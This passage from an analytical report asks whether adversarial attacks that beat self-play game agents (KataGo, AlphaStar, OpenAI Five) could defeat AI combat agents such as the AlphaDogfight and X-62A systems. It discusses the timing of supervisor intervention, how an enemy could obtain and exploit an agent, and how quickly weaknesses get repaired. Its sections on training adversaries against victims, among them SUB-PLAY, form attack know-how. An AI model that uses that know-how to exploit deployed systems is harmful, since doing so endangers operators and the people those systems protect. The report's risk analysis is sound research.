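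MaNa's win in the eleventh game does not settle whether speed protects an agent from being exploited. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost when it no longer had one of its superhuman advantages, but that advantage was its view of the whole map, not its speed. The new agent had also trained for only half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. During training, agents with as little practice had lost to those agents 94% of the time.

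For the anonymous games on Battle.net, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 different actions in any five seconds. Computation and the connection delayed each response by about 110 milliseconds. AlphaStar also chose in advance when to next observe the game, on average after 370 milliseconds but sometimes after several seconds, so it could react late to surprises. Vinyals and colleagues report that it averaged 183 to 211 effective actions a minute, depending on the race it played, compared with 165 to 205 for people. Its highest rates were 571 to 823, compared with 873 to 4,166 for people, who can produce very high rates by holding down a key. A professional player approved the limits, and TLO co-wrote the paper.

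Under these limits AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level but no longer beat the very best players. Its lower speed may explain some of that difference, but this version also had to use a camera and play all three races. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained agents on one map with one race, varied only the limit on their actions, and rated them against a fixed set of opponents.

| Limit on actions, compared with the normal one | Elo rating |
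|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the normal speed limit barely changed the agent's rating, but removing the limit lowered it by 148 points. With that gap, the unlimited agent would be expected to win only about 30% of games against the agent with the normal limit. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that the faster agents may have perfected their control of individual units during training instead of learning varied strategies. If that is right, speed can make a weakness more likely, because an agent that can win by reflexes is under less pressure to learn other ways to win. But the ratings measure ordinary playing strength, and nobody trained an adversary against each of these agents to see which was the most exploitable.

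Older StarCraft programs are better evidence that a fast agent can still be easy to exploit, because professionals beat them by provoking mistakes. Many controlled every unit separately and sustained thousands or even tens of thousands of actions a minute. According to Vinyals and colleagues, none had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player. Their defeats show that people can beat a much faster program if its decisions are poor enough, but most of these programs relied partly on hand-written rules, so the results don't show how a fast agent trained by self-play would do.

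### Can a fast agent win before the trap closes?

Speed could plausibly protect a weapon better than it protected these programs, because many exploits take time to set up. The Go adversary needed more than a hundred moves to surround the loop, and a Dota 2 player who pulled creeps had to collect several waves of them. Go gives the adversary that time because players take turns, so a program cannot get more moves by playing faster. KataGo was also far ahead for most of the games it lost but could not turn its lead into an immediate win, whereas a combat aircraft with a comparable advantage might shoot its opponent down.

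AlphaStar's early matches fit this argument. Korzekwa could not tell whether the agents that beat MaNa had the weakness that MaNa exploited in the eleventh game. If they did, they may have won through their control in battle before he could find it. A weakness like that would still exist, but it would matter less in practice.

How much speed helps depends on how long the exploit takes. The simulated runner fell over when it saw the adversary lying in a strange position, so a quicker response would only have made it fall sooner. Speed gives no protection when the agent's own reaction is the mistake. It helps most against a plan with many steps, but only if the agent uses the extra time to interrupt the plan. KataGo had plenty of chances to save its stones but kept playing elsewhere.

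An opponent may also be able to choose when the fast fighting begins. The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times avoided the large battles in which the agent was strongest and attacked its buildings instead. In the eleventh game against AlphaStar, MaNa dropped Immortals into the agent's base from a flying transport. Some players who watched the game thought AlphaStar was ahead until it got stuck dealing with these raids. In both cases, people who would probably have lost a direct contest of reflexes made the agent respond to a different kind of attack.

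The same could happen in war if the enemy can stay out of range, send decoys, or get into position before the agent detects anything. The enemy may then spend hours preparing for an encounter that lasts seconds. It has less freedom to prepare if the agent can force a fight, as when two aircraft meet at close range and neither can safely turn away. Speed should therefore protect an agent better in some kinds of combat than in others, depending partly on which side can safely wait.

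### When should a human take over?

One possible safeguard is to let the agent act quickly by itself but have a human supervisor take over when it is in trouble. An obvious signal for the supervisor is the agent's own estimate of its chance of winning. In Go, however, KataGo's estimate usually collapsed just before it lost the loop of stones, so an alarm triggered by that drop would have come too late to save them.

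Wang and colleagues also measured the error in KataGo's predictions throughout each game. In the games it lost, the error stayed well above its normal self-play level for most of the game, and came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. In some games, KataGo's prediction swung wildly before settling on a loss. A supervisor might notice those swings, but would have only a few moves to decide whether they meant anything.

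A person could help KataGo without being better than it at Go, since Tseng and colleagues say that amateurs can defend against their attacks virtually every time. The difficulty is knowing when to step in, so the researchers' definition of a robust agent leaves that choice to an imaginary observer who knows everything. An agent is robust if this observer could never reliably get a much better result by handing some decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The researchers argue that real supervisors would often have to either foresee the agent's failures or be better than the agent in every situation. If they were better in every situation, there would be little reason to use the agent.

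None of the tested Go programs meets this standard, so human intervention could have saved games that the programs lost. But the standard assumes that a person intervenes with perfect timing, which a confidence alarm does not provide. Higher speed makes the timing harder. If a combat agent made a decision every 370 milliseconds, the average interval between AlphaStar's observations, a warning one decision before disaster would give the supervisor about a third of a second to understand the situation and respond.

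A second program trained to attack the agent might detect the danger earlier, since the Go adversary's own estimates changed more gradually than KataGo's, but the developer would first have to find the attack. An alarm could also respond to unfamiliar situations instead of low confidence. In the robot experiments, however, the victims' network activity was only slightly more unusual against an adversary than against random movement, so an alarm sensitive enough to detect the adversary might also go off whenever an opponent did something strange but harmless.

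## Are combat agents trained like game agents, and has one been beaten this way?

Weaknesses in Go and video-game agents matter for weapons only if combat agents learn in a similar way, as the argument's second premise assumes. The best public evidence comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that ended in August 2020. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, wanted to know whether AI could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft within visual range. It selected eight teams, from a university institute to Lockheed Martin, to each build an agent that could fly a simulated F-16 fighter.

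### How Heron Systems trained its agent

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and a series of practice opponents for the teams. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents ranging from Zombie, which flew straight and level at a fixed speed, to AlphaMav0, which learned through self-play without human examples. AlphaMav0 fought earlier versions of itself, facing the stronger ones more often. Whenever it won a large enough share of these fights, the system saved a frozen copy for later versions to fight. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar also practised against frozen copies of themselves.

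Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees, won the contest with a method even closer to AlphaStar's. Its lead machine-learning engineer, Ben Bell, said that Heron used only reinforcement learning, with no hand-written rules from experts. The company trained a league of agents with different rewards, neural networks and ways of flying. According to The Decoder, AlphaStar's success inspired this variant of self-play. Tech Monitor reports that the agent Heron entered had trained against 102 others by the end.

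Lockheed Martin, the runner-up, also used reinforcement learning, but gave its agent more human guidance. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes three policies, each trained with its own reward to handle a particular part of a fight. A fourth policy chose which of the three flew the aircraft at any moment. The developers used expert knowledge of air combat to design the rewards.

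The second premise therefore holds for Heron's agent. Bell said that training against so many different agents "made us robust enough to beat any opponent". AlphaStar's league also included exploiters, which trained only to find the main agents' weaknesses. Bell did not mention such agents in the remarks Tech Monitor quotes.

Training in a league with exploiters can make agents much stronger but still leave them easy to beat for an opponent trained against them. *FightLadder* (2024) tested several training methods on video fighting games, in which two characters fight at close range, a setting very different from air combat. Agents trained in a league had Elo ratings about 340 to 600 points above those of agents that had simply learned side by side, though the league agents had also trained for about 14 times as many steps. The researchers then froze each agent and trained a new opponent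 against it until the opponent stopped improving. These opponents won 94% of their fights against the league agents.

### What the simulator rewarded

The F-16s in the trials had only a gun, and the simulator didn't model the bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within about one degree of where its nose was pointing. If *d* is the distance in feet, the damage per second was

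(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500.

The rate was 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet, and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or flew below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

These rules favour an agent that can keep its aircraft's nose pointed very precisely at a target. The simulator also gave each agent the exact position, speed, orientation and health of both aircraft, without the errors of real sensors. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic. Aviation Today (2020) reports that a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school, who helped present the event, called the Heron agent's aim "superhuman" but warned that the simulation was very different from real F-16 combat.

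Heron's agent won while adjusting its controls only about 10 times a second. The simulator accepted commands 50 times a second, and Bell thought that most of the other teams' agents used that rate. Bell said the lower rate made Heron's agent fly more smoothly. It also forced the agent to choose a path that would keep the opponent in its sights for the next few seconds, because it had fewer chances to correct its aim.

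### Five fights against a pilot

During the three-day final event, Heron's agent shot down other programs 213 times and lost 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative news organisation. It beat Lockheed Martin's agent in the deciding match by 16 kills to 4. On 20 August it faced an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and flew the same kind of simulated aircraft as the agent. Heron's agent won all five fights without being hit.

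The agent usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired as they closed, and swerved away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, Air Force and Navy pilots normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart and avoid flying directly at each other. These rules prevent accidents, and they also make sense in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The simulator's rules for winning did not discourage near misses, so the agent learned a tactic that Banger had been trained for years to avoid.

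The headset put Banger at a further disadvantage. Pilots in real aircraft watch for small changes in how an opponent is flying, which are harder to see in virtual reality, while the agent received exact measurements. But Banger also didn't feel the physical strain of hard turns in the simulator. Banger made several turns in the last fight at nine times the force of gravity, which would have put a heavy strain on a pilot in a real aircraft.

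That last fight is the most informative. Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that the agent won the first four fights quickly as the two aircraft repeatedly flew at each other. In the fifth, Banger turned sharply away to gain distance. DeMay and colleagues say that this let Banger survive the opening passes for the first time and prolonged the fight, though the agent still won. Banger had seen the agent's earlier matches and knew it would attack head-on, but after four quick defeats had only one fight left to try something different.

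Five fights are too few to measure even ordinary skill precisely, since a pilot who could beat the agent 30% of the time would still lose five in a row about one time in six. Five is also far too few to search for a hidden weakness; the public needed hundreds of games to beat OpenAI Five for the first time. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, so two quite different agents got the same result under these rules. Both results are good evidence that agents can beat expert pilots in this simulator, but they are very little evidence about whether either agent could resist an opponent trained to beat it.

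Bell told Sandboxx News that if the agent estimated a 51% chance of a kill as it flew towards an opponent, it would take that chance. If the estimate were wrong in the way KataGo's confidence was, a combat agent would fly into a trap. Nobody has shown that Heron's agent made such errors. Bell trusted it because "in all the ways we tested it, it was superior to its opponent", but the same was true of KataGo until someone trained an adversary against it.

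### From the simulator to real aircraft

The trials were preparation for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which put AI agents in control of the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing software. The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in September the aircraft fought practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. In the US Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the agents first practised defensive manoeuvres and then flew nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the agent off, but never had to during the dogfights.

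Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials would not say who won, citing national security, but said that the agents had "performed well". The tests were mainly about safety. Colonel James Valpiani, the commandant of the Air Force's test pilot school, said that trusting an agent meant checking whether it achieved its aims while obeying the established rules for pilots. An agent can pass that test and still lose every fight to an opponent who knows its weakness.

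The X-62A's agents also differed from Heron's in the simulator because they had to obey those rules. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the team wrote safety software for the agents and that, according to DARPA, the aircraft never broke the norms for safe flight. An agent bound by those norms could not have used the tactic that beat Banger, at least in the form that brought aircraft within 100 feet of each other. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said the flights had also revealed gaps between simulated and real tests.

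In its account, the Air Force calls the agents "machine learning" and does not mention reinforcement learning or self-play. Of the companies involved, Lockheed Martin and EpiSci had competed in the earlier contest, and Shield AI had bought Heron in 2021. This suggests some continuity with that contest, but companies can change their methods, so it is only indirect evidence of how the agents learned.

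The testers changed an agent's software while the aircraft was waiting to take off, and switched between versions of the same agent in the air between practice fights. Agents that can be replaced this quickly are very different from the frozen victims in most of the experiments, though this was a test programme with engineers standing by. DARPA says that the flights continued in 2024. Johns Hopkins APL says that the Secretary of the Air Force flew in the cockpit on 2 May that year while an agent controlled the aircraft.

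Sweden followed in 2025, when the manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an agent built by the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter in practice combat beyond visual range, where pilots depend on radar and long-range missiles. One flight was against a crewed Gripen D. An opponent has more time and distance to mislead an agent at this range than in a dogfight, but the agent also has more chances to detect that something is wrong.

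The US Air Force also plans to fly drones called collaborative combat aircraft alongside its crewed fighters, and the first two prototypes flew in 2025. Valpiani said in 2024 that the work on the X-62A contributed directly to that effort, and that the same people would lead the tests. The drones still may not carry a dogfighting agent trained through self-play, because a drone that mostly carries missiles or sensors for a crewed aircraft may need little of what Heron's agent learned. William Gray, the test school's chief pilot, similarly said of the X-62A that dogfighting was only a problem to solve so that the team could start testing autonomous systems in the air.

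### How researchers train air-combat agents now

Published research describes training methods more clearly than the flight programmes do, though armed forces may eventually use different ones. *AgilePE* (2026), which trains drones to chase and evade each other, calls self-play the dominant approach to aerial contests, from air combat to multi-drone sports. It also warns that simple self-play can cycle without improving, or collapse when one side becomes too strong. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a closely related fault, in which an agent learns to beat its current opponent and forgets how to beat earlier ones. Both papers discuss AlphaStar's remedy of keeping old opponents and practising most against the difficult ones.

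Swiss researchers have used league training for groups of aircraft. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate policies for attacking and escaping, and a commander policy that chooses which one each aircraft follows. Two members of the team work at Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. The simulation keeps all the aircraft at the same altitude and gives the agents perfect information. In a second project, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to three-dimensional combat, again with league training.

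Developers of these agents have therefore adopted both the game researchers' training method and league training, the main defence developed against that method's weaknesses. Like AlphaStar's league, their leagues may still miss attacks that no member discovers.

### What most military autonomy does instead

Far more weapons use software for navigation, target recognition or terminal guidance than use a learned combat policy. Pope and colleagues wrote that the automatic flight software then in service, such as autopilots and systems that stop aircraft from flying into the ground, followed fixed rules. They attributed this to a lack of trust in AI. In 2024 Valpiani said there was still no way to certify an aircraft for flight if machine learning controls it.

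Target recognition often uses machine learning, but developers usually train it on labelled images rather than through contests with an opponent. In terminal guidance, a person typically chooses a target and the software steers the weapon over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Neither task requires a policy for outmanoeuvring an enemy who fights back. These systems can fail, but the evidence from Go and StarCraft is little help in estimating how often.

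Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a well-known failure of this kind. A DARPA official told Scharre about a system for detecting people, which engineers had spent several days improving while Marines walked around in front of it. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another approached disguised as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. The account depends on one official's recollection, and a single trial with eight people cannot show how often such tricks would work.

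People sometimes cite this story alongside KataGo's defeat, and both systems did fail in situations that their training had not covered. But the Marines won because the system did not recognise them as people, a failure that a better detector would have prevented. KataGo had the exact position of every stone and still chose the wrong moves. The simulated runner likewise received accurate measurements of its opponent's body, then fell over. The Marines also did not develop their disguises by practising against the system, as an attacker does when training an adversarial policy.

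Developers would repair the two weaknesses differently. Engineers can improve a detector by training it on more examples of people in boxes and disguises, or by adding a sensor that responds to body heat. To fix a faulty combat policy, they have to change how the agent decides what to do. An autonomous fighter would need both a detector and a policy, so an enemy could look for mistakes in either.

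### Attacks on simulated drones and aircraft

There appears to be no public case of someone training an adversary against a combat agent in service and beating it. This is weak evidence that such agents are safe, because few weapons are known to carry a learned combat policy, outsiders cannot download one to practise against as they could with KataGo, and a military that found a serious weakness would have good reason to keep it secret. The public experiments all use simulations, most of them much simpler than the one in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

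Ma and colleagues developed SUB-PLAY with drone swarms in mind, but tested it on two simple games in which points move around a flat surface. The victims are a team of predators that have learned to hunt together. The attacker controls the prey, which are faster than the predators and try to avoid being caught. The second game adds food for the prey to collect and a forest that hides any agent that enters it.

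The attacker may not see all the predators, which makes it hard to learn one policy that works in every situation. SUB-PLAY therefore trains a separate policy for each number of predators in view. Against three predators there are four policies, covering every case from seeing none to seeing all three. Some cases are rare, so the policies also learn from one another's experience, especially when their cases are similar. During an attack, each prey counts the predators it can see and switches to the matching policy.

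The table shows results from the first game, in which two prey face three predators. The attacker failed to see each predator about a quarter of the time. "Simple prey" move in a straight line at a fixed speed and change direction when they hit something.

| Predators | Prey | Rounds in which the predators caught prey | Collisions per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Simple prey | 90% | 12.6 |
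| Trained | Trained by self-play | 92% | 14.3 |
| Trained | Trained with the earlier attack method | 78% | 7.8 |
| Trained | Trained with SUB-PLAY | 58% | 3.1 |
| Following fixed rules | Simple prey | 26% | 0.7 |
| Following fixed rules | Trained with SUB-PLAY | 31% | 0.6 |

The earlier method is the one Gleave and colleagues used, adapted for teams. Across all tests in the first game, SUB-PLAY cut the predators' performance to 52–56% of its level against simple prey, depending on what limited the attacker's view. In the second game, it cut their performance to 59%. Training the attacker took 25 to 46 minutes on average, compared with 18 to 32 hours for the predators.

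SUB-PLAY's prey may not have been exploiting a mistake. They mostly fled to the edge of the map at full speed and then dodged, which is a sensible plan for anything faster than its pursuers, and it still worked when they could not see the predators at all. The last two rows of the table are better evidence of a targeted attack. Against predators that followed fixed rules, SUB-PLAY's prey were caught slightly more often than simple prey were, so their tactics suited the trained predators and were not simply a better way to escape. But the fixed-rule predators were far weaker hunters than the trained ones, so the comparison cannot show how the attack would do against a different team as skilled as the trained one.

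Ma and colleagues also tried to protect the predators, but five rounds of retraining against the attack did not stop it. They then gave the predators several policies to switch between, which made almost no difference when the attacker could practise against all of them. When the attacker could practise against only a third of them, the attack usually became less effective, by 43% in one case, though it became slightly more effective in a few.

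*Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (Han, Cheng and Lv, 2024) reports the closest published experiment to real air combat. The experiment trained an agent to fly a simulated F-16 with realistic flight dynamics, but it did not train an attacker against that agent. Once a second, the agent chose one of eight standard manoeuvres. It practised against a single opponent that followed hand-written rules for chasing, escaping, adjusting its speed and protecting itself. The self-protection rule made the opponent climb if it went below 1,000 metres and fly straight to recover if it became too slow.

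The agent learned to beat this opponent in 85.75% of fights. One of its tactics was to dive towards the ground, wait for the opponent to climb to safety, and then chase it. In effect, the agent had found a weakness in its training partner, as an adversarial policy does in its victim.

The researchers then removed some of the opponent's rules and tested the agent again without retraining it. Against four opponents without the self-protection rule, which is meant to prevent crashes, the agent won only 53% to 56.5% of fights and lost about 31%. It did better against two opponents that kept the rule but could not use the escape manoeuvres, winning 70% or slightly more and losing about 15%. Removing the self-protection rule made the opponent harder to beat, probably because the agent had learned to rely on the opponent following it.

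The agent still won more often than it lost against all of these opponents, and none of them had trained to beat it, so this was not an adversarial attack. It had also learned from one scripted opponent, which is much narrower training than Heron's league provided. Its success against the self-protection rule still points to a problem for real aircraft, which need such rules too. An enemy that knows a drone will always climb at a certain height, or turn away at a certain distance, can plan around that reaction even if the rest of the drone's policy has no serious weakness.

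## Could a wartime enemy find such a weakness and keep using it?

An enemy can exploit a predictable drone, such as one that always climbs at a certain height, only after working out what it will do. The argument about weapons depends on an enemy finding such a weakness and using it repeatedly before anyone repairs it. Attackers did both in Go, but under conditions that would be rare in war. The victim program did not change, and the attackers had a copy to query, unlimited retries, the exact rules, and a full view of the board.

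### What an enemy would have to work with

An enemy could try to recreate these conditions by capturing a weapon, stealing its software and design files, building a simulator, or watching the weapon fight. The table gives a rough judgement of what each method could supply.

| What the Go attackers had | Captured weapon | Stolen files | Home-built simulator | Watching battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
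| A copy to query | Yes, if the software still runs | Yes | Only a substitute | Only examples of behaviour |
| A victim that does not change | Until the next update | Until the next update | Yes, but the real weapon may differ | No, but changes may be visible |
| Unlimited retries | Yes, if the software runs in a simulator | Yes, with a simulator | Yes, against the substitute | No |
| The exact rules | Physical limits and sensors | Design limits, perhaps the training simulator | Only as good as the data behind it | Real results to check against |
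| Full information | What the weapon can detect | How it uses what it detects | Only in practice fights | Partial and often late |

Secrecy helps most by keeping an enemy from getting a copy of the agent. Anyone can download KataGo, but armed forces can keep a combat agent's software to themselves. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warn that a military could lose this protection by building on a public model, because an enemy could download the same model and search it for weaknesses. Adapting a public model to a new task usually changes only a small part of the network, so the weaknesses would probably remain. A model developed in secret may be much harder to exploit, but it costs more. Their main example is image recognition, where public models are common, and a dogfighting policy is less likely to start from one.

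An enemy may recover a crashed weapon with its software on board. The weapon's makers can encrypt the software or design it to erase itself, so capturing a weapon doesn't guarantee a working copy. But an enemy that got the software running in a simulator would have the same gray-box access as the Go attackers, and would not need to understand how the network works.

Espionage could supply even more, since stolen files might include the simulator in which the agent trained. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), a paper for the digital rights organisation the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that attackers have a large advantage in cybersecurity and that states may be willing to pay a high price to break into a weapon. An enemy that could do so might not need an adversarial policy, however. Eckersley points out that when weapons share code, an enemy that seizes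 control of one drone may be able to seize them all. Wang and colleagues similarly note that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move could simply make it resign. An adversarial policy would be more useful to an enemy that had stolen a copy of the agent but could not break into the weapons in service, because it works through ordinary manoeuvres.

In principle, an enemy could train a network to imitate the weapon from records of its behaviour, then practise against the imitation, but gathering enough records from battles would be slow. Wang and colleagues note that Bui and colleagues used tens of millions of time steps to imitate agents in continuous-control tasks, and expect Go to require even more. Heron's dogfighting agent adjusted its controls about ten times a second in fights of up to 300 seconds, so one fight would supply at most 3,000 examples. The enemy would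 have to record more than 3,300 fights in detail to collect ten million.

An enemy may find it more practical to train a substitute using published methods, look for weaknesses in it, and try them on the real weapon. The cyclic attack carried over from KataGo to other Go programs, especially when a person who understood the attack was playing. But those programs were built similarly, and nobody outside the armed forces knows how closely two countries' combat agents would resemble each other.

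A captured or stolen copy also goes out of date. Wang and colleagues found that an attack developed against an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later ones, so an enemy with an old copy might learn little about the current weapon. But in the nine-round experiment in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, adversaries trained against a new defender could usually beat the older defenders too. An enemy with the current version might therefore also be able to beat weapons that had not been updated.

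A failed attempt in Go uses only some computing time, so an attacker can easily try again. In battle, a failed attempt may mean losing an aircraft and its crew. An enemy without a copy or a good substitute would have to experiment in combat, and whether this is practical depends on how often the weapons meet. Advanced fighters might meet only a few times in a war, but small drones are far more numerous. Just Security, an online publication on law and security, reports that Ukrainian firms were producing up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day by early 2026. If that many drones carried the same learned policy, an enemy could soon have more encounters with it than the 459 games the public needed to beat OpenAI Five for the first time.

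Confirming that an exploit works takes far fewer attempts than finding it. Against an agent that wins 99% of ordinary fights, an enemy would win at least two of five fights by luck only about one time in a thousand. An exploit is therefore easier to recognise when the agent is normally very good.

The Go attackers also trained under the same rules used in the tests. An enemy's simulator would contain errors about how the weapon flies and what it can sense, so an attack that works in the simulator might fail in the field. These errors matter most for an attack that needs precise timing or positions. An attack based on a general idea, like Pelrine's version of the cyclic attack, should tolerate more error.

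The weapon's developers face the same difficulty, because they too train the agent in an imperfect simulator. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an essay on military automation, revisits the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence project. Parnas argued that fire-control software has to make assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy can change those weapons on the day of battle. An enemy that guesses one of these assumptions may be able to defeat the software without an accurate simulator.

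Go players can see the whole board, whereas an enemy in war may not know where a weapon is, which version of the software it carries, or whether a person is flying it. Ma and colleagues showed that an attack can still work with only a partial view. But an enemy that can't tell which agent it is fighting will struggle to combine what it learns about that agent from different encounters, or to know when to use an exploit. AlphaStar's opponents had much the same problem because it played on anonymous accounts.

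### How quickly do armies adapt in Ukraine?

The war in Ukraine gives some of the best current evidence of how quickly armies find and repair weaknesses in uncrewed weapons. Phachulia (2026), in *Innovation Under Fire*, writes that the war has shortened development cycles from years to weeks or even days. The Australian Army Research Centre also reports faster adaptation, based on interviews between 2024 and 2026 with Ukrainian soldiers, industry representatives and other experts.

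CEPA, a think tank that studies European security, gives more specific estimates. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, concluded that the two sides were developing new drones and new defences against them on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought the cycle usually took a few months but could shorten to a few weeks. Both estimates are informed judgements about the overall pace of development, and neither measures how long each weakness lasted.

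Each improvement gives the other side a reason to respond. Brull (2026), the chief executive of FibreCoat, writes that Ukrainian reconnaissance drones led Russia to develop better jamming and short-range air defences. CEPA calls speed of adaptation Ukraine's central advantage and says that hundreds of small factories have appeared during the war. Ukraine now makes more than 90% of its battlefield drones, so its developers are close to the soldiers who discover the problems.

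The loss of a shared component can affect many weapons at once. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian forces in Ukraine from using Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research organisation, assessed that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range. It also reported that Russian forces were looking for alternatives and, since late 2025, had been using mesh networks, in which devices relay signals for one another. Ukraine did not have to find a technical weakness, because SpaceX could switch off the service. But the case shows how much damage the loss of a shared component can cause and how soon an army starts working around it.

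An enemy may also leave a known weakness alone. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian radio links that resist jamming by switching between frequencies. The switching is predictable, so in theory Russia could spoof the links, deceiving the receiver with false signals. In practice, Russian forces seem much better at drowning out signals with noise than at systematic spoofing. A weakness may therefore last because the enemy lacks the skill to exploit it or has an easier method.

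These examples concern radio links and other equipment, not policies trained through self-play. A drone that loses its radio link fails in an obvious way, but if a learned policy makes a bad decision, investigators may find nothing broken in the wreckage, and a few losses may look like bad luck. The enemy can make the weakness harder to notice by exploiting it only when it matters most.

Feldman and colleagues describe how intruders with Russian support spent two years in Yahoo's network before anyone detected them. A military would probably notice missing aircraft sooner than Yahoo noticed stolen data, but it might take a long time to discover why the agent had lost, especially if the records were lost with the aircraft.

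Once developers know the cause, retraining could be fast enough to keep up with the cycles in Ukraine. The first round of retraining in the nine-round experiment took 14 GPU-days. A hundred of the same processors could do that in less than four hours if the work divided perfectly. After KataGo's developers first repaired it, Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary for about 1,155 GPU-days to recover much of its strength. The same hundred processors would take just under 12 days, slightly less than Bendett's shortest cycle.

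These times leave out most of what a military has to do. It must collect records of the defeats, build practice fights that reproduce them, test the new policy for other faults, and install it on weapons in the field. An attacker starting again would also need to get a copy of the repaired agent or learn about the changes by fighting it.

The whole repair can be very quick under favourable conditions. Scharre describes how professional poker players sometimes found situations that the program Libratus had not worked out properly, and its developers ran extra calculations for those situations overnight. But the developers knew the rules exactly, could study the games, and had a break in play every night. A combat agent's developers might have none of these advantages.

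### Two illustrations

The damage from an exploit depends on how often the enemy can use it. As an illustration, suppose an agent wins 99% of ordinary fights but only 5% of fights in which the enemy uses an exploit. If the enemy uses it in a share *p* of fights, the agent's overall win rate is

0.99 × (1 − *p*) + 0.05 × *p* = 0.99 − 0.94*p*.

The agent's win rate falls to 50% when *p*, the share of its fights in which the exploit appears, is 0.49 / 0.94, or about 0.52. If the exploit appears in only 10% of its fights, the agent still wins almost 90% overall.

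An expensive weapon may need better than even odds. Suppose the agent's aircraft costs nine times as much as the enemy's, and the loser of each fight is destroyed. The agent then has to win 90% of its fights for the two sides to lose equipment of equal value. The enemy can push the agent's win rate below 90% by using the exploit in slightly less than 10% of fights.

The speed of repair matters just as much. In a hypothetical 26-week campaign with the same number of fights each week, the enemy uses the exploit in 80% of fights until developers repair the agent. Before the repair, the agent wins about 24% of its fights. Over the whole campaign, it wins 93% if the repair takes two weeks and 61% if it takes 13 weeks. These two delays match the ends of Bendett's range, but the other numbers are invented. The calculation assumes that the repair works and the enemy finds no new exploit, which is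 optimistic given what happened in Go.

As a second illustration, suppose a military has ten weapons with independent designs, each with a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. The chance that all ten are flawed is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the ten weapons instead share one design, that chance is 10%.

On average, one weapon in ten is flawed whether the force uses identical copies or ten independent designs, and with ten designs there is about a 65% chance that at least one has a flaw. But with ten designs the whole force is very unlikely to fail at once, and an enemy would have to find a separate exploit for each flawed design. Feldman and colleagues call reliance on a single model "a predictable single point of failure" for this reason. One advantage of identical copies is that a successful repair to one can be installed on all of them.

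The figure of one in ten billion holds only if the designs are independent, and the Go results give reason to doubt that. The cyclic attack has beaten programs from several different developers. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* says each program could be vulnerable for its own reason, but considers a shared cause more likely. Ten manufacturers that all used self-play and similar networks might produce agents with related weaknesses.

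Even a small chance of a shared cause makes it far more likely that the whole force is flawed. If there is a 5% chance that a common training method gives all ten designs the same flaw, the chance that the whole force is flawed is at least 5%, or 500 million times the probability calculated for independent designs. Buying from ten manufacturers would still help, but much less than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests.

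### Do results from games carry over to war?

In 2019, before anyone had beaten KataGo, Feldman and colleagues warned that an opponent's AI could find and exploit the weaknesses of simple combat systems. They expected this to become a permanent part of military strategy, but hoped that more resilient systems would cope with the complexity of battle. KataGo is far from simple and was still beaten, which makes it harder to separate exploitable systems from resilient ones.

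Eckersley argued a year earlier that developers have little control over the battlefield. War also lacks the settled rules of Go and Dota 2. Agents trained by reinforcement learning can behave very badly in conditions they did not train for, including strange situations an enemy creates deliberately. Eckersley therefore recommended keeping such systems out of combat until researchers made major advances in reliability.

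The later Go experiments strengthen this case. If developers could not protect an agent even under Go's fixed rules, they will probably find it harder to protect a weapon that faces jamming, decoys and unfamiliar vehicles. But the fixed rules also helped the attackers, who could practise the same trap millions of times and be sure it would work the same way in a real game. An open battlefield gives the enemy more kinds of attack to try, but makes it harder to develop any one of them into a reliable exploit.

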